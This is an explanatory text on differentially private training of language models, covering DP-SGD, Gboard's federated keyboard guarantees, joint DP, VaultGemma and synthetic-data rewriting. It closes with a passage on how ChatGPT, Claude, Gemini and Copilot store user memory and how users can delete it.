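Capped updates, low-rank adapters and duplicate removal all reduced memorization in experiments, but those experiments covered only the attacks that the researchers tried. Differential privacy (DP) limits how well any attack can work, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. It does this by limiting how much one unit of data, such as a message or everything one person typed, can change what training produces.

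### The definition

Training involves randomness, so the same data can produce many different models, some more likely than others. Let M be a training procedure, D a dataset that includes Ruth's data, and D′ the same dataset without it. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. This must be true for every dataset and every unit in it, not just for Ruth's.

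S can be any event, such as "the finished model completes 'my card number is' with Ruth's digits". Suppose training without her data would produce such a model one time in a million. Leaving δ aside, training with her data can produce one at most 2.7 times in a million if ε is 1, and about 3,000 times in a million if ε is 8. The maximum ratio between the two probabilities grows exponentially with ε, so it is about 3,000 times as large when ε is 16 as when ε is 8.

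δ allows for a small chance of failure. A procedure that published one randomly chosen record out of n would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, even though it exposes somebody completely every time. This is why Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, prefer a δ below 1/n. Google calculates its keyboard guarantees with δ = 10^-10.

The guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows. Abadi and colleagues allow for an attacker who can read all the weights and may even have written the rest of the training data. Nothing done to the finished model weakens the guarantee either, so an operator can compress the model, install it on phones and let strangers prompt it.

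### Clip, add noise, keep count

The standard method of private training is DP-SGD, a modified form of ordinary gradient descent. Each step has four parts:

1. The program picks a random batch, including each training example with a small probability q.
2. It computes a separate gradient g for each example and shrinks any whose length exceeds a limit C, replacing g with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C). With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
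3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every weight's total, and divides by the batch size.
4. It adjusts the weights using this noisy average.

Clipping limits how much any one example can change the sum of the gradients, and the added noise hides a change of that size. Each step still reveals a little, so a program called a privacy accountant adds up the privacy loss over the whole run. Random sampling reduces that loss considerably, because an attacker can't tell whether Ruth's message was in a given batch.

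The resulting ε is an upper limit, and better mathematics can lower it without changing the training. For a run with 1% of the data per batch, σ = 4, 10,000 steps and δ = 10^-5, the best earlier accounting method gave an ε of 9.34, and the method of Abadi and colleagues gave 1.26. They acknowledge that their analysis assumes the program picks each example independently, while their software shuffles the data and cuts it into batches.

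### Private training without random sampling

Google can't choose phones at random for federated learning because a phone takes part only when it is charging and on an unmetered connection. For this reason, Ramaswamy and colleagues made no formal privacy claim for their Spanish keyboard model. Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues solved the problem in *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning without Sampling or Shuffling* (2021) with DP-FTRL ("follow the regularized leader"), which works whatever order the data arrives in.

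In its basic form, the model after any round equals the starting model minus the learning rate times the sum of all gradients so far. The server therefore needs accurate running totals, which it can get from a tree of partial sums. With eight rounds, it computes a sum for each round, for each of the pairs 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8, for each of the blocks 1–4 and 5–8, and for all eight rounds together. It adds noise once to each sum. The total after round 7 is then the block 1–4 plus the pair 5–6 plus round 7, which contains three noise terms instead of one for each of the seven rounds.

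A phone that takes part in round 6 affects four of the sums, so each needs more noise than if the phone affected only one. Over 1,000 rounds, though, a phone that takes part once affects at most ten sums, and the final total combines six. By Kairouz and colleagues' formula, the noise in the final model still has only about a quarter of the standard deviation that independent noise in every round would need for the same guarantee without random sampling. The noise is correlated across rounds because successive totals share many of the same noisy sums, so the server in effect later subtracts part of the noise it added earlier.

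A phone that takes part repeatedly can affect the same sum several times, so the guarantee depends on how often it returns. In Gboard, a timer on each phone enforces a waiting period. For Spanish in Spain, *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* reports that a 24-hour timer kept a phone's appearances at least 313 rounds apart, and a 144-hour timer at least 526. The conference version of Kairouz and colleagues' paper overlooked the effect of repeated participation and so understated the privacy loss from making several passes through the data with a single tree. They later published a correction.

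Gboard's models use a noise multiplier of 7, so the noise added to the sum of the phones' updates for each weight has a standard deviation seven times the maximum length of one phone's whole update. Averaging over at least 6,500 phones per round keeps this noise small enough for the model to learn patterns that many people share.

### What the guarantee means for a secret

Suppose that Ruth's message contains a secret s, chosen at random from a set R of equally likely options, and that it appears in only one protected unit. An attacker studies the finished model and makes one guess. For each possible secret, the definition gives

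Pr[guess is s, trained with s] ≤ e^ε · Pr[guess is s, trained without s] + δ

A model trained without Ruth's message is the same whatever her secret was, so the attacker's guess is right with a probability of 1/|R| on average. Averaging both sides over all the options therefore gives

chance of a correct guess ≤ e^ε/|R| + δ

For a nine-digit number and ε = 8, the limit is about 3 in a million. The limit is higher for an attacker who can check guesses, because its first term grows in proportion to the number of attempts. A thousand attempts raise the limit to about 0.3%.

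Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, prove a more general limit on an attacker's success, based on their chance of success without the model. DP guarantees less for facts that are easier to guess beforehand. At ε = 8, the limit is about 30% for a four-digit PIN and above 99.9% for a yes-or-no fact, such as whether Ruth is pregnant. An attacker may succeed much less often than these limits allow. For state-level data from the 2020 US census, with ε = 10.6, a standard analysis limited an attacker's improvement over guessing to a figure above 99 percentage points. Kulynych and colleagues lowered that limit to 52 points by using the full curve of trade-offs between false alarms and misses instead of one pair of values for ε and δ.

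In *Defending against Reconstruction Attacks with Rényi Differential Privacy*, Stock, Shilov and colleagues (2022) similarly prove that, at some noise levels, an attacker who already knows a long secret could tell that it was in the training data, but one who doesn't know it couldn't extract it. To test this, they fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text containing the words "John Doe's credit card number is" and 16 random digits. Without DP, the model gave the right number a probability of 67%. With DP, they could not fully reconstruct the number, even with their weakest noise and with the sentence sampled up to 280 times as often as the others. They tried only one prompt, so the proof is stronger evidence than the experiment.

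### One message or one person?

The guessing bound applies only if the secret appears in a single protected unit. If training protects each record separately and Ruth's number appears in k records, the simplest rule multiplies ε by k and δ by (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). The table gives the resulting limits on a single guess for ε = 8 and δ = 10^-10.

| Secret | In one record | In two records | In three records |
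|---|---|---|---|
| Four-digit PIN | 30% | No limit | No limit |
| Nine-digit number | 3 in a million | 0.9% | No limit |
| Sixteen-digit number | 1 in 10 billion | 3 in 10 million | 0.09% |

For the nine-digit number in three records, the formula gives an upper limit of about 26 on the probability, which guarantees nothing because no probability exceeds 1. Tighter limits exist for DP-SGD, but the protection still weakens with every copy, and people often repeat themselves. In the Enron data prepared for fine-tuning in *Mind the Privacy Unit!* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024), the median sender had 2 records, the average was 13.2 and the busiest had 5,049.

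In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) measured how much personal information models leak despite DP. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models on European court cases, Enron emails and reviews of healthcare providers, with and without sentence-level DP (ε = 8). They then had each model generate about four million tokens without a prompt and looked for names, places and other personal details from the training data, ignoring any that the public GPT-2 also produced.

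| Training text | Details recovered without DP | Details recovered with sentence-level DP |
|---|---|---|
| Court cases | 23.0% | 3.0% |
| Enron emails | 7.2% | 2.3% |
| Healthcare reviews | 13.6% | 6.5% |

Lukas and colleagues explain that differential privacy (DP) hides who wrote a text, not who it is about. If several coworkers email each other that Jane Doe has cancer, DP can hide each sender's contribution while the model still learns the diagnosis. Details that occurred more often in the training data leaked more often.

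Some of the remaining leakage may be coincidence. Only 3% of the details written by the model trained on court cases with differential privacy were in its training data, so an attacker would have had little idea which to believe. For the Enron emails, however, the figure was 12%.

The unit that a guarantee protects therefore matters as much as its ε. Google's VaultGemma, an open model with a billion weights, has a low ε of at most 2, but its protected unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025, *VaultGemma*). The same document can enter the training data up to seven times, and the guarantee counts repeated sequences as separate units. When the researchers prompted the model with 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples, they found no memorization, unlike in the non-private Gemma models. The formal guarantee still does not cover everything one person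 wrote.

User-level DP covers text that one person repeats across many records, because D and D′ differ by all of that person's text. In the version of DP-SGD that Chua and colleagues describe, the program picks random users, averages the gradients of several records from each, and clips each user's average before adding noise. The Enron sender with 5,049 emails then has the same maximum influence on the model as someone with one email. A number that Ruth texted a hundred times is as well protected as one she texted once, as long as nobody else typed it. If her brother and their parents typed it too, the table applies again, counting people instead of records. A door code shared by sixteen neighbours gets no useful protection at these values of ε.

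### Gboard's numbers

Google protects each device, so the guarantee covers a person only if they use one phone. Someone who types on two gets weaker protection.

The company states its guarantees in a different unit, ρ, from a variant called zero-concentrated DP. A rough conversion is

ε ≈ ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ))

Gboard's reported range of ρ = 0.2 to ρ = 2 corresponds to an ε of about 4.5 to 15.6 when δ = 10^-10. The table applies this formula to some of the next-word models that Google tested on users in 2023.

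| Keyboard | Estimated phones | Rounds | Most times one phone took part | ρ | Approximate ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, US (with secure aggregation) | 15 million | 1,360 | 2 | 0.25 | 5.0 |
| Portuguese, Brazil | 16.6 million | 3,600 | 3 | 0.45 | 6.9 |
| German, Germany | 3.2 million | 930 | 4 | 0.48 | 7.1 |
| English, India | 7.7 million | 1,290 | 6 | 1.14 | 11.4 |
| Portuguese, Portugal | 0.8 million | 530 | 8 | 1.86 | 14.9 |

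The formula slightly overestimates ε. Google's more exact calculation gives 4.49 for the US model and 13.69 for the Portuguese model. If a user typed a nine-digit secret on only one phone, these values limit the chance of guessing it in one try to about 9 in 100 million in the US and 1 in 1,100 in Portugal. For a four-digit code, the US value limits the chance to about 1%, while the Portuguese value doesn't limit it at all. Smaller language communities generally get weaker protection because each training round uses a larger share of their phones and each phone is reused sooner.

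Each figure also covers a single training run, and values of ρ add up. Spanish users in Spain had an earlier next-word model with ρ = 0.81, a newer one with 0.35 and a separate model with 0.89 that ranks candidate words during typing. A phone that helped to train all three could have a combined ρ of 2.05. Within a run, the guarantee covers every intermediate version of the model, so comparing one round with the next reveals no more than the stated limit allows. The guarantee depends on Google's server adding the noise correctly, and it excludes any privacy lost by trying out different training settings.

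### Why a user-level private model can't fit one person

The guarantee applies equally to useful facts and secrets. Suppose that Ruth calls her brother "Bodger", and that a keyboard trained without her text would suggest this name after "see you soon" one time in a million. With user-level DP at ε = 8, a keyboard trained with her text can suggest it at most 0.3% of the time, so it cannot reliably offer her the nickname without breaking the guarantee.

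User-level DP therefore suits a shared model, which has to learn what many people have in common, but makes no sense for a personal model. If all the training text is Ruth's, removing her leaves none, so a private model would have to be almost the same as one that never trained on anything. A better algorithm can't avoid this, because the definition requires it.

An operator could instead protect each of Ruth's messages separately. Her personal model could still learn habits that run through thousands of messages, such as how she signs off, while a number she typed once would stay hidden. This wouldn't protect a number she types every month. One person's messages are also a small dataset, so the noise would be large compared with what the model could learn from them.

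### Joint differential privacy

Ruth doesn't need protection from her own keyboard, only from other people. Joint differential privacy builds this into the definition. Bietti, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Personalization Improves Privacy-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Federated Learning*, write M₋ᵢ(D) for everything that the system gives to users other than user i. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in user i's data, they require

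Pr[M₋ᵢ(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M₋ᵢ(D′) ∈ S] + δ

User i's personal model can depend on their own data without limit. The protection holds even if all the other users pool their text and personal models, provided that user i does not share their own model.

A system can meet this definition by splitting the model in two. The server trains a shared part with user-level DP and publishes it. Each user's device trains a local part on that user's text, without noise, and combines it with the shared part. Other users' devices receive only the shared part, which is already private, so whatever they compute from it is also private.

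In the simplest case of Bietti and colleagues' algorithm, each phone adds its local weights θᵢ to the shared weights w. At every step, the phone computes a gradient for both. It updates θᵢ locally, clips the gradient for w and sends that gradient to the server, which averages the gradients from all users, adds noise and updates w. The setting α determines how fast w learns relative to θᵢ. At α = 0, all learning is local, which is perfectly private but works poorly for someone who has typed little.

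Their error bound includes a term for the error added by privacy, proportional to √(α · d · ln(1/δ)) / (N · ε), where d is the number of shared weights and N the number of users. Doubling the number of users halves this term, but more text from each user doesn't reduce it. As users accumulate text, lowering α and relying more on the local part therefore becomes more attractive. The bound assumes a convex loss, where any local minimum is also the global minimum. Neural language models don't have convex losses, but the privacy guarantee doesn't depend on this assumption.

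Smart Compose already had a similar structure, with a shared network and a table of each user's own phrases. If Google trained the shared network with user-level DP, the combination would satisfy joint DP. *Private Model Personalization Revisited* (2025) applies the idea to systems whose users learn a compact shared representation and then train their own models on it. LINEUP, with its eight-number code for each user, has a similar split. *Learning across Data Owners with Joint Differential Privacy* (2023) extends joint DP to organizations that each hold many people's data. Each organization can learn freely from its own records, while the others can learn almost nothing about any individual in them. The medical-record experiments lacked this protection when participants combined their adapters.

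Joint DP does not protect the local part of the model. After a sync error like SwiftKey's, a stranger would have a model trained on Ruth's text without added noise. If the operator keeps her adapter on its servers, the guarantee doesn't limit what its staff can read from it. It also doesn't cover text her model writes for someone else, such as an email to a colleague that mentions her diagnosis.

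## What does differentially private training cost in practice?

Clipping and noise protect people by making a model learn less from each of them, so a private model usually predicts text worse than an ordinary one trained on the same data. An operator can recover some of the accuracy by using more computing, more contributors or a weaker privacy guarantee. How much each of these helps depends mostly on the size of the model and the number of contributors.

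### A small model with and without privacy

In 2018, Carlini and colleagues measured the drawbacks of differentially private training on their news model, which had 600,000 weights. They added one canary to the text and trained the model at six privacy levels with DP-SGD, the standard method, which clips gradients and adds noise to them.

| Training | ε | Test loss | Exposure in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
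| Ordinary | none | 1.17 | 31.0 |
| Private | 1,000,000,000 | 1.26 | 2.8 |
| Private | 200,000,000 | 1.32 | 3.2 |
| Private | 89 | 1.34 | 2.1 |
| Private | 5.26 | 1.41 | 1.8 |
| Private | 1.21 | 1.59 | 2.3 |
| Private | 0.65 | 1.69 | 1.1 |

Test loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the losses were calculated with natural logarithms, as is usual, the model trained without differential privacy typically gave the correct next character a probability of 31%. The model with the loosest privacy guarantee gave it 28%, and the one with the strictest gave it 18%.

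Private training also ran 10 to 100 times slower. DP-SGD has to compute and clip a separate gradient for every example, whereas ordinary software computes only the total gradient for the batch. Later software has narrowed this gap by clipping many examples' gradients in parallel.

The choice of optimizer also affected accuracy. All the models in the table used RMSProp, which adapts the step size for each weight. A model trained with plain gradient descent and no differential privacy reached a loss of 1.86, worse than every private model in the table.

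### Noise too weak to prove anything

At ε = 10^9, differential privacy allows one example to make an outcome more likely by a factor with over 400 million digits, which is effectively no limit. Yet exposure fell from 31.0 bits to 2.8, and the search program no longer found the canary. A canary the model had never seen would score 3.2 or more about one time in nine, so six private models could easily produce the scores in the table without having retained anything.

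This result is worth taking seriously. A card number usually appears in few examples, and clipping caps how far each example can move the weights, even if the noise is negligible. In the federated simulation by Thakkar and colleagues, capping each phone's update also reduced memorization, and adding noise did not reduce it further. Carlini and colleagues also cite other experiments in which measured leakage was orders of magnitude below the limit that ε sets, with a gap that widened as ε grew. Weaker noise also raised the test loss less, by 8% at ε = 10^9 compared with 36% at ε = 1.21.

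However, the experiment used only one kind of attack, on one canary per model. Jayaraman and colleagues recovered passwords that had low exposure scores, and Lukas and colleagues recovered some personal details even at ε = 8 per sentence, a much stronger privacy setting. A company also can't recall a keyboard model from millions of phones once somebody invents a better attack. Clipping with a little noise is better than no protection, but the operator then depends on its own tests and can't promise anything about attacks it hasn't tried.

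### How Gboard pays for its noise

Google's keyboard has the best-documented trade-offs of any product with a formal privacy guarantee. According to *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, its models in 2023 were single-layer networks of 2.4, 4.4 or 6.4 million weights, depending on the vocabulary. Google launched more than twenty of them, with ρ between 0.2 and 2 and a noise multiplier of 7.

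Noise on that scale would ruin a model trained on a few hundred phones per round, but larger rounds reduce its effect because averaging divides the noise by the number of phones. Google compared rounds of 500 phones and a noise multiplier of 0.54 with rounds of 6,500 phones and a multiplier of 7. Both settings leave noise of about a thousandth of the clipping limit on each weight. On more than three language tasks, the models trained with larger rounds were as good or slightly better. Since ρ falls with the square of the multiplier, the larger multiplier divides ρ by about 170 if each phone takes part equally often in both settings. The actual reduction is smaller because larger rounds bring each phone back sooner.

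For Google, the main burden of private training is therefore the time it takes on phones. One US English model took 1,360 rounds, or nearly nine million training sessions on charging phones, and a Brazilian Portuguese model took 3,600 rounds, or more than 23 million sessions.

Training on public web pages first reduces the amount of private training needed. For British English, this pretraining let the model reach the same accuracy with about 1,000 fewer rounds, or 6.5 million fewer sessions. Fewer rounds also mean a smaller ρ. The benefit shrank with more public text, so Google used half of its web collection. The privacy guarantee doesn't cover those web pages, which can also contain personal information. *VaultGemma* argues more generally that combining ordinary pretraining with private fine-tuning can give people a false sense of security.

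Tuning also takes time. When Google tried a method that sets the clipping limit automatically during training, the German next-word model made no progress in its first 1,000 rounds. A fixed limit worked as well or slightly better and failed less often.

Live tests on users compared the private models with the ones they replaced. In Germany, Britain, France, Italy and Portugal, the old models were n-gram tables, which count short runs of words. Users there picked the private models' suggestions 3.3% to 8.3% more often, mostly because neural networks outperform n-gram tables. The next comparison is a better measure of how private training affects performance, because the old models were also neural networks but had no privacy guarantee.

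| Keyboard | ρ of the new model | Change in suggestions picked | Change in prediction accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, US | 1.31 | −0.39% | +0.11% |
| English, US (with secure aggregation) | 0.25 | −0.30% | +0.15% |
| Portuguese, Brazil | 0.45 | +0.18% | +0.29% |
| English, India | 1.14 | +0.19% | +0.40% |
| Spanish, Mexico | 0.64 | −0.15% | +0.29% |

These differences are tiny, but they don't isolate the effect of the noise. Zhang and colleagues credit the near-neutral US result to public pretraining and better tuning. The older networks might have improved too if Google had retrained them the same way without noise.

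### Why smaller languages get weaker guarantees

In a small language community, each phone is reused for training sooner. With about a million phones and 6,500 per round, the wait between a phone's turns is at most 153 rounds, which makes a strong privacy guarantee hard to reach over 3,000 rounds.

Smaller rounds don't solve this problem. Each phone would wait longer between the rounds it joins, but the noise would have to shrink in proportion to the round size to preserve accuracy. Google's calculations show that larger rounds usually give a better privacy guarantee if the population of phones is big enough.

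A larger population of phones doesn't always lead to stronger privacy. Google estimated nearly ten million phones for Mexican Spanish, but a model it later launched there had ε = 11.58, a weaker guarantee than the 8.19 it reached for Portugal with a twelfth as many phones. Privacy also depends on the number of training rounds, the size of each round and the waiting period between a phone's sessions, and few of Google's 2023 models came close to the longest possible wait.

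### Better noise, 2024 to 2025

Google's next saving came from the noise itself. In Gboard's original method, the tree of partial sums, the server in effect takes back some of its earlier noise in later rounds. McMahan, Xu and Zhang (2024), in *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice*, present a way to do this more efficiently, called BLT. The server keeps a few running records, or buffers, of the noise it has added. In each round it computes

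added noise = fresh noise − (ω₁·buffer₁ + … + ω₄·buffer₄)

and then updates every buffer:

new buffer = θ·old buffer + added noise

Each buffer has its own ω, which sets its weight, and its own θ, which sets how slowly it fades. In one of Google's settings, the four values of ω are about 0.007, 0.106, 0.190 and 0.197, which add up to 0.5, so the server subtracts half of the first round's noise in the second round. After the third round, only 37% of that noise remains in the running total that determines the model. The privacy calculation accounts for this cancellation.

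Matrix factorization, an earlier method of cancelling noise, worked about as well as BLT but needed hundreds of buffers. On the Stack Overflow simulation, BLT gave next-word accuracies of 24.9% at ε = 8 and 23.1% at ε = 2, while a strong version of the tree method gave 24.5% and 22.5%. Tightening the guarantee from ε = 8 to ε = 2 lowered BLT's accuracy by nearly 2 percentage points. BLT's lead over the tree method at ε = 2 was about a third of that.

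On real keyboards, McMahan and colleagues held accuracy roughly constant and took the benefit as privacy.

| Keyboard | Estimated phones | Rounds | ε with the earlier method | ε with BLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, Brazil | 16.6 million | 2,000 | 1.32 | 1.25 |
| Indonesian | 8.9 million | 2,350 | 9.29 | 3.93 |
| Spanish, Spain | 4.2 million | 1,280 | 4.82 | 3.46 |
| Portuguese, Portugal | 0.8 million | 430 | 11.27 | 10.19 |

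The earlier method was the tree method for Indonesia and Portugal but matrix factorization for Brazil and Spain, so the improvements aren't directly comparable. Brazil had enough phones that each needed to take part only once. For Portugal, doubling the phones per round from 3,000 to 6,000 and training for 320 rounds lowered ε further to 8.19, the value for the model Google launched.

Google took more than three years to give all its federated keyboard models a formal privacy guarantee. It launched the first, for Spanish, in February 2022 and had replaced the last model without a guarantee by May 2025, according to McMahan and colleagues.

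### Sealed hardware, 2026

Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, describe a different way for Google to train Gboard's models. The phone encrypts its training text and uploads it once, instead of training a model itself. Before uploading, it checks a public log that lists the only programs allowed to process the data. Those programs run on servers in trusted hardware, the sealed processors that in 2023 Google had described as a future possibility. A key service, also in sealed hardware, releases the decryption keys only to the listed programs, which release only results with noise added.

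This removes much of the waste in the older system. When the older system trained a Japanese model over 38 days, 35.5 million phones were available at some point, but only 8.5 million contributed. Another 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received one but could not finish it. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all.

Having every upload also lets the program space out each phone's appearances as far as possible. Over 5,000 rounds of training an English model, the old schedule could include one phone up to eight times, sometimes only 561 rounds apart. The new one included a phone at most three times, at least 1,822 rounds apart. To reach a ρ of 0.232, the new system needed a noise multiplier of 5.16, while the old one would have needed 9.54.

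In a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group, the best new English model had a privacy parameter of ρ = 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the model in use. Typing speed and the share of words that people corrected did not change measurably. Training took three weeks instead of two months. By the rough conversion for δ = 10^-10, ε fell from about 8.3 to 4.7, which lowers the limit on an attacker's chance of guessing a secret in one try almost 40-fold.

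However, the messages now leave the phone. Google still calls the system federated learning, under a definition it revised in 2024 to stress users' control over their data. For the first time, outsiders can read the published program and check that it adds the noise, but the secrecy of the uploads now depends on the processors. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current processors have known security limitations.

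### Why large models pay more

DP-SGD adds noise to every weight, while clipping holds the length of each example's whole gradient to the same limit C however many weights there are. With noise multiplier σ, batch size B and d weights, the noise in the averaged gradient has a typical length of

σ · C · √d / B

For Gboard's largest 2023 models, the noise is about 2.7 times the clipping limit before any cancellation. These models can still learn because the noise points in random directions and partly averages out over many rounds, while the useful signal accumulates. With the same settings, the noise for a model with a billion weights would be about 34 times the limit. Reducing it to 2.7 times would take about 80,000 phones per round.

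McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, worked out how to divide a fixed amount of computing between a larger model, larger batches and more training steps. They trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million weights at 18 noise levels and fitted the loss as a function of model size, number of steps and the ratio of noise to batch size (σ/B). For any proposed run, they could then calculate the noise required for a given ε and estimate the loss.

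The best model under DP was usually at least ten times smaller than the best one without it. Rules made for ordinary training gave poor results even when ε was huge, and well-chosen settings saved between 5 and 100 times the computing for similar quality and privacy. Sometimes extra computing hardly reduced the loss at all unless ε or the number of contributors also grew. A standard approximation for DP-SGD with large batches helps to explain this:

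σ/B ≈ constant · √(T · ln(1/δ)) / (N · ε)

T is the number of steps and N is the number of protected units in the data. The right-hand side does not depend on the batch size. Beyond a certain point, larger batches require so much more noise that they no longer help. Only more contributors or a weaker guarantee will help then. McKenna and colleagues note that when people contribute several texts each, N has to count people. More text from the same users therefore doesn't help.

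### VaultGemma

Google used these methods to train VaultGemma, an open model with a billion weights, with ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. *VaultGemma* reports training for 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's own AI chips, with batches of about 518,000 sequences. That is about 53 trillion tokens, or roughly four passes through a dataset of 13 trillion. The team shortened the sequences to 1,024 tokens partly to make such large batches feasible. The final loss was within 1% of the prediction.

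The table compares VaultGemma with a newer Google model of the same size and with GPT-2, a 2019 model that is 50% larger. The first three tests are multiple-choice, and TriviaQA measures factual recall.

| Test | Blind guessing | VaultGemma | Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | about 25 | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (sensible continuations) | 25 | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
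| SIQA (social situations) | 33 | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |
| TriviaQA | near 0 | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

VaultGemma's developers conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 is unrelated to privacy, because VaultGemma follows the older Gemma 2 recipe.

A guarantee for whole people, rather than single sequences, would require more noise. VaultGemma's training text contains nearly 13 billion sequences. If 100 million people had written it, N would be about 130 times smaller, and the same ε would require far more noise. Google's published guarantees for whole devices cover keyboard models of at most ten million weights, a hundredth of VaultGemma's size.

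### Who bears the loss

Google's live tests report averages for a whole language, which can hide a loss that falls on a few people. If one user in ten types a word, about 650 phones in a round of 6,500 push the model towards it. If one in 10,000 types it, fewer than one phone per round does so on average, and the noise is seven times the size of the largest update a phone can send. This suggests that the model learns common words easily and rare ones slowly or never, which puts people at a disadvantage if they use dialect words, the names of small towns, or the vocabulary of uncommon jobs or illnesses.

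VaultGemma's scores loosely fit this pattern. Its largest gap to Gemma 3 is on TriviaQA, where many answers depend on facts that occur in few documents. But it beats GPT-2 on the same test, so other differences between the models matter too. A direct test would compare keyboard models trained with and without differential privacy on text typed by small groups of users.

Federated training also gives some people more influence for reasons unrelated to noise. Phones that are available more often, or at unpopular hours, are more likely to take part. For that model, 27 million Japanese phones were available but never contributed. In the newer system, all the phones that upload text take part about equally often.

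### Training on rewritten text

An operator could also train on artificial text instead of users' own. For a formal privacy guarantee, a company trains one model with DP and uses it to generate any amount of new text. The guarantee carries over to that text, so any number of further models can train on it without the usual limits on memorization. However, the first model still loses as much accuracy as DP training normally takes away, and its text will lack whatever it failed to learn. Gboard's models are already pretrained on text written by public language models, but McMahan and colleagues cite evidence that they still need real typing to work well.

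In a cheaper version, which has no privacy guarantee, a language model rewrites each private record and the company trains on the rewrites. Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026) compared this with DP-SGD at ε = 8 per record in *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*. They generated 5,000 artificial patient records and added between 1 and 64 copies of each of 100 more, which contained invented drug names such as "Mabsartinib". They trained adapters for two open models, with 4 and 20 billion weights, and measured how readily each model predicted the invented drug when given either the start of the record or a question about the patient.

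The model trained with DP-SGD leaked little but was less capable than those trained with most of the alternatives. Replacing names, addresses and other identifiers with placeholders barely reduced leakage, since an invented drug isn't an identifier. The best balance of privacy and capability came from instructing the rewriter to replace any rare detail that could single out a patient with a plausible fictional one. Both this method and DP-SGD resisted extraction even when the training data contained 64 copies of a record. The formal guarantee is too weak to explain DP-SGD's resistance, because under the simple rule for repeated records, 64 copies raise an ε of 8 to 512.

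The ranking may not hold for private messages, because the records all followed one format and each secret was a strange word that a good rewriter can spot. A sentence about a friend's divorce can be private without containing such a word. Zhao and colleagues mainly report how the methods ranked, so the direction of the trade-off is clearer than its size. They also cite other work in which generated text still revealed whose data had gone into it.

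Rewriting also introduces errors. In the paper's example, the rewriter replaced the invented drug with imatinib, a cancer medicine, for a patient whose only listed problems were high blood pressure and tooth decay. When another language model graded the rewrites, its privacy scores closely tracked the measured leakage, but models trained on the rewrites it rated highest for quality tended to be less capable. The rewriter also has to read every original record. The strongest rewriter tested was GPT-5.5, which runs on OpenAI's servers, so a company that used it on real messages would have to send its users' text to OpenAI.

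## What do AI assistants store about their users, and can users see and delete it?

Differentially private training limits what a model's weights retain, but it doesn't protect an assistant's stored memory, which the operator keeps as readable text so that the assistant can repeat a user's details accurately. Ruth's risk from this memory depends on which details the software saves, whether she can find them and whether deleting them works.

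### From an old chat to a new one

The simplest form of stored memory is a list of saved facts, like the note with Ruth's card number that the software pasted above her question about train times. An assistant can also keep a running summary, which the model rewrites as new chats come in. With retrieval, the software keeps the old chats unchanged and searches them when they seem relevant. If Ruth asks how far she got with her tax return, the software finds the matching passages and adds them to the input.

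Commercial assistants combine these methods. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources. The newer version of ChatGPT's memory keeps updating one broad summary, while the older version keeps a list of separate items. Some users can switch between them.

Claude now saves notes by topic during the chat, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. For most users, these notes replaced a summary that the software rewrote every 24 hours. By default, Claude doesn't save notes on sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics, though users can turn this on. It never saves government ID numbers or financial account numbers, even on request. Ruth's card number should therefore stay out of the notes, but it remains in the chat where she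 typed it, which Claude can search if she has a paid plan.

Google began extending Gemini's recall of past chats to free users worldwide in February 2026 (9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Past Chats’ personalization to free users*, 2026). If the user allows it, Gemini can also draw on Gmail, Photos and Search history (Google's *Make the switch*). Microsoft's Copilot also saves details from conversations. Microsoft may use chats and saved memories to personalize ads for adults who don't subscribe to Microsoft 365 and haven't turned personalized ads off.

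Memory is on by default for most people. Anthropic and Google say so for their personal accounts, and Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) report the same for ChatGPT and Copilot in *FORGETMENOT*. The table gives the companies' rules for consumer accounts, with one detail about Gemini from Make Tech Easier's *Google Gemini Will Soon Remember Your Old Chats*.

| Assistant | Memory on by default? | What a user has to do to remove a detail |
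|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | Delete the saved memory, the chat it came from and any file or connected app that contains it |
| Claude | Yes, except on Team and Enterprise plans | Delete the note as well as the chat, because deleting the chat leaves the note |
| Gemini | Yes, for adults | Delete the chats from the activity page, or set them to expire after 3, 18 or 36 months |
| Copilot | Yes | Delete the memory, or all memories, in the settings, because turning memory off deletes nothing |

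Anthropic's redesign made deletion harder in one respect. Under the old design, a deleted conversation dropped out of Claude's summary within 24 hours. Now a user who deletes a chat about an illness has to remember that a separate note about it may exist.

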